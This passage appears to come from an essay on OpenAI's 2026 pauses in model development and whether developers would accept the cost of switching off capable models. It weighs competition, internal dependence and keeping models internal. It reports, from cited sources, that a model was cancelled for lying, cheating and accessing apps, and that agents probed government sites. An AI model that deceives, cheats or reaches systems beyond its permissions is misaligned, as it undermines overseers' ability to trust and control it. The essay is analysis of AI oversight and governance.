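Yudkowsky and Soares also write that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. The pauses barely test this, because they applied to research and to models that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI also kept releasing new products during this period. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the month after it cited Astra's possible hacking abilities as a reason to slow down. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

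An unreleased model has no customers to petition for it, as GPT-4o's customers did, and no outside organisation has built its work around it, as the Pentagon had with Claude. OpenAI's position was closer to that of the freight company in its first month, when the dispatchers were still in the building. Of the three decisions, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to giving up revenue, but customers still had GPT-6 Astra and were unlikely to miss a model they had never used.

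OpenAI itself relied on the models it stopped. The September pause covered their use with tools, so it probably interrupted employees who worked with them as agents. This dependence is likely to grow. The company expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Once that happens, switching off every capable model at once would also disable much of the defence. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping an older, well-tested model for security work, much as the freight company could keep a few dispatchers.

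Competition also makes pausing harder. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a post that the pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They want shared rules that would also bind rivals, because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Even asking for a joint slowdown carries some legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

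OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report published by KQED. Its two pauses lasted less than a month in total. A company can make up that much time, but it could lose customers, staff and investors if it paused for a year. The two pauses are poor evidence that any developer would accept those losses.

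If a developer kept its strongest models for internal use only, they would be easier to switch off because the public would never come to depend on them. But this would not make them safe, since the incidents behind both of OpenAI's pauses happened during its own testing and training. A company that used such a model for its own research and security would also come to depend on it, and outsiders would have less chance to notice problems.
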